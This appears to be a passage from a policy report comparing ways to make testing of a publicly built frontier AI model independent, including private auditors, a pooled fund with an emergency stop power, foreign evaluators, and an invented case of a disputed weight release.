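Outsiders have interests too. Sweden might hope to join the laboratory, and Canada might want access to its next model. If several countries agreed to test one another's models, each would have a reason to be lenient, since the others would later test its own. A network of national institutes could reduce this temptation by assigning testers to models at random. It would also have to bring its own computers so that it did not depend on the founders'.

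A foreign evaluator may be most useful repeating a few important tests, which takes fewer people than a full evaluation. If its results differed from the official ones, somebody would have to explain why.

### A pooled fund and the power to stop

Accredited private firms could also do the testing. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors for frontier AI because the systems change quickly, require specialist skills and contain confidential information, which makes government audits difficult. They also favour private auditing because it spreads power over AI oversight among several organisations. Governments would set the standards for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent audits. With a publicly built model, however, the government that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation would also be the developer.

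The other weakness is that, under several American proposals, developers would choose and pay the firms that certify them. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. This would probably have less effect on a public laboratory, because taxpayers would pay the premium and a government that expected to cover any losses might not buy insurance at all.

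Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating laboratories pay into one fund, which an independent body would administer. The fund would pay for a team inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees. The team would take any problem it found to a named senior manager, then to the laboratory's board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

At the end of this path would be the power to stop a short, published list of actions:

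- starting a training run above a set amount of computing;
- releasing a model above a set level of ability;
- letting AI agents act outside a closed test environment.

One person would hold this power, and the laboratory's chief executive could not give that person orders or dismiss them. An emergency stop would be brief unless the independent body extended it. The laboratory could appeal quickly, and anyone who overrode a stop would have to publicly record their name and reasons. The supervisor would also have to record decisions *not* to use the power. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Switzerland's financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

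One proposal is to start with a contract between the laboratories and the supervisor, since legislation takes time. Its proponents concede that a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move its work abroad. A government could avoid a stop even more easily, by changing the law. For a joint laboratory, the founders could write the stop into a treaty that could be amended only if all their parliaments agreed.

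Under the outline, the independent body would have five to seven members, with no seats for the laboratories it judges. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor could provide more than 20% of the fund. But if seven states founded a public laboratory and paid equal shares, each would contribute about 14%, within the limit, and together they would still provide the whole fund. The limit would then not make the body any more independent of them, so all of a laboratory's founders should count as one contributor.

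The plan is also unclear about what the independent body would know. According to the outline, it would judge laboratories' public answers about who controls them and would not inspect models. But elsewhere in the plan, it has to decide whether to extend an emergency stop, which it could hardly do without examining evidence about the model. It would need technical staff or outside experts whom neither the laboratory nor the supervisor had chosen. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

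### The designs side by side

The table shows how each design would probably work if a government adopted it without extra safeguards.

| Design | Control | Appointment | Budget | Access | Publication | Power to stop a release | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in the laboratory | Laboratory | Director or owners | Laboratory | Full | Laboratory decides | None; it advises | AI Office in the EU, otherwise little |
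| Agency under the funding ministry | Sponsoring minister | Minister | Ministry | Good, if the minister insists | Minister can delay | Needs the minister's support | Parliament and courts |
| Agency under another ministry | Second minister, same cabinet | Second minister | Cabinet | Fair; ministries negotiate | Second minister can delay | Cabinet settles disputes | Parliament and courts |
| Statutory authority | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament | Legal right | Authority decides, except for secrets | Yes, if the law grants it | Courts; parliament |
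| Evaluator from another state | Its own government | Its own government | Its own government | By invitation or treaty | Founders may object | None without a treaty | Diplomatic pressure |
| Private firms and pooled fund | Firm's owners; accrediting body | Firm | All contributors | By contract | Set by contract | Set by contract | Courts; loss of accreditation |

More independent evaluators tend to have less access, except for the statutory authority, which can have a legal right to see everything. It is also the only design that can stop a government's laboratory without the government's consent at the time. Its main weakness is that the legislature that granted these powers can take them away. An evaluator from another state can't prevent that, but its published results would make the reason for the change harder to disguise.

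### A contested release at a joint laboratory

This example and all its numbers were invented for this report. Seven European states set up a laboratory and host its computers. The laboratory trains a model that can carry out long computer tasks by itself, and plans to publish the weights on 1 June. Under its safety rules, it may not publish the weights of a model that can break into more than 10 of 50 simulated company networks without human help.

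In one design, an owners' board runs the laboratory much as in CFG's blueprint, with a representative from each state, a Commission seat to break ties, and expert advisers whom the board appoints. In the other design, a treaty creates a separate authority that answers to the European Parliament. It has five members with seven-year terms, a budget fixed for five years, and its own computers. An evaluator from an eighth state repeats the authority's most important tests.

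| Step | Owners' board decides | Treaty authority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Board, on the director's advice | The treaty sets it before training |
| Start of training | Board | Board, once the authority accepts the testing plan |
| Tests during training | Laboratory's own team | Authority, on two fixed dates |
| Final tests | Expert advisers, in the time the director allows | Authority, with at least 20 working days |
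| Disputed result | Board, by majority vote | Authority, then an appeals panel within 15 days |
| Release | Board | Board, unless a stop is in force |

Under the owners' board, training finishes late and the director gives the advisers five days. Using standard tools, they get the model to break into seven of the 50 networks. Two advisers ask for three more weeks because the model came close on six others. The director replies that ministers from all seven states have accepted invitations to the launch, and the board votes five to two to publish. In July a university team with better tools gets the model to break into 16 networks. The Commission can order the laboratory to withdraw the model, but the Commission's own representative sat on the board that released it, and thousands of people have already downloaded it.

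The design in this version failed because the people who wanted the launch controlled both the testing time and the final decision. Nobody broke a rule or falsified a result. A better threshold would not have helped, since the five-day test was unlikely to reveal what the model could do.

Under the treaty authority, the final tests last 20 days and the model breaks into 16 networks. The authority publishes a summary and stops the release for 30 days. The laboratory appeals, arguing that few criminals could build the tools the testers used. The eighth state's evaluator finds only nine successful attacks, but it had only eight days and simpler tools. The panel upholds the stop because the authority followed the method it had published before training. The laboratory then offers the model through its own servers, where it can monitor users and cut them off. CFG's blueprint suggests a similar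 move away from published weights as risks grow.

This design can also fail. The stop applies only to the release, so one of the founding states adapts its own copy of the model for its intelligence service. The AI Act does not cover that use, and the authority never sees the new version. Three other founders, annoyed by the delay, propose raising the threshold from 10 networks to 20, which would let the model pass. They have to propose the amendment in public and persuade seven parliaments, which at least makes the change slower and more visible.

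The authority might also be wrong. If the laboratory is right about the tools, hospitals and small companies have lost a free model for little gain in safety. The authority would face criticism for releasing a dangerous model but very little for delaying a useful one, so it may become too cautious. An appeals panel that could examine the evidence as well as the procedure would correct some of these mistakes, though it would need its own experts.

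### Scarce experts, leaks and delay

Europe may have too few specialists to staff both a frontier laboratory and a separate evaluator, which is a strong argument against seven national evaluators. If each of the seven founding states hired 20 specialists, they would need 140 in total, while a joint authority might manage with 40 and a few visitors from an eighth state. The joint authority would have to pay enough to compete with the laboratory. CFG warns that hiring restrictions have held back existing EU institutions, and wants the laboratory exempted from them. The evaluator would need the same exemption, or the laboratory would hire away its best people.

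Outside evaluators also increase the number of people who could leak a model's weights or the recipe for an attack. Testing inside the laboratory's secure rooms would reduce this risk, because the testers would not need to take copies away, but it would not remove it. Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that a key challenge, shared with arms control, is letting sceptical outsiders verify a system's safety without weakening its security. Still, a laboratory that trusts several hundred researchers with a model should be able to admit a dozen evaluators with the same clearance. If the laboratory will publish the weights anyway, the risk of leaks matters mainly in the weeks before release and for the most sensitive test results.

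The United States has tried to handle security by keeping the whole process inside government. Under a 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for AI models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside government can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in publicly funded research centres that already have secure buildings and cleared staff, while leaving the final decision with the agencies. These centres don't rely on AI companies for money, but the Defense Department funds them, so they would be a poor choice for testing that department's own model.

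Adding an evaluator takes time. The executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer releases it to selected partners, which suggests how long a delay officials will tolerate. If a laboratory needs nine months to build a model, four weeks of final tests make the process about 10% longer. Evaluators could shorten the wait by preparing their tools during training. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long each generation took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. If building kept getting faster while checking did not, the public could see the evaluator falling behind before it missed something serious.

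### Rival companies and democratic control

Private evaluators who earn most of their income from American laboratories might exaggerate the dangers of a European public model or assess it using its competitors' methods and assumptions. Government evaluators can also become too close to industry. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* criticised a proposed American working group on AI oversight that would reportedly include only government and industry, and called for independent researchers, consumer groups and others to take part.

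A fund that assigned evaluators by lot would stop both the laboratory and its competitors from choosing them. The fund could also exclude anyone with a current contract from a rival. The laboratory would need the right to see the method, challenge the result and ask another team to repeat the test. The field is so small that some of the second team will probably have worked with the first, so an evaluator from a public institute would be a useful check on a private one.

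The democratic objection is the hardest to answer. Voters can remove the ministers who founded a laboratory, but not the officials who stop its model. Germany made a similar argument about its energy regulator and lost, partly because EU law had already set the regulator's goals. An AI evaluator would need similarly clear goals. Kalkar and colleagues would let lawmakers decide which systems need independent verification, but not let private evaluators decide which risks justify intervention. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the AGI project's board to technical safety and leave foreign policy to others, but admits that the two overlap. Fear of falling behind a rival country can easily affect how much risk a board accepts.

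Elected politicians could also make the final decision on release without controlling the evaluator. If an authority blocked a model's release, parliament could vote to allow it after publishing the evaluator's findings and its own reasons. This would sometimes allow the release of a dangerous model, particularly if the government had a large majority. But members of parliament would have to vote for the release by name, knowing what the testers had found, and the seven governments could not decide privately among themselves.
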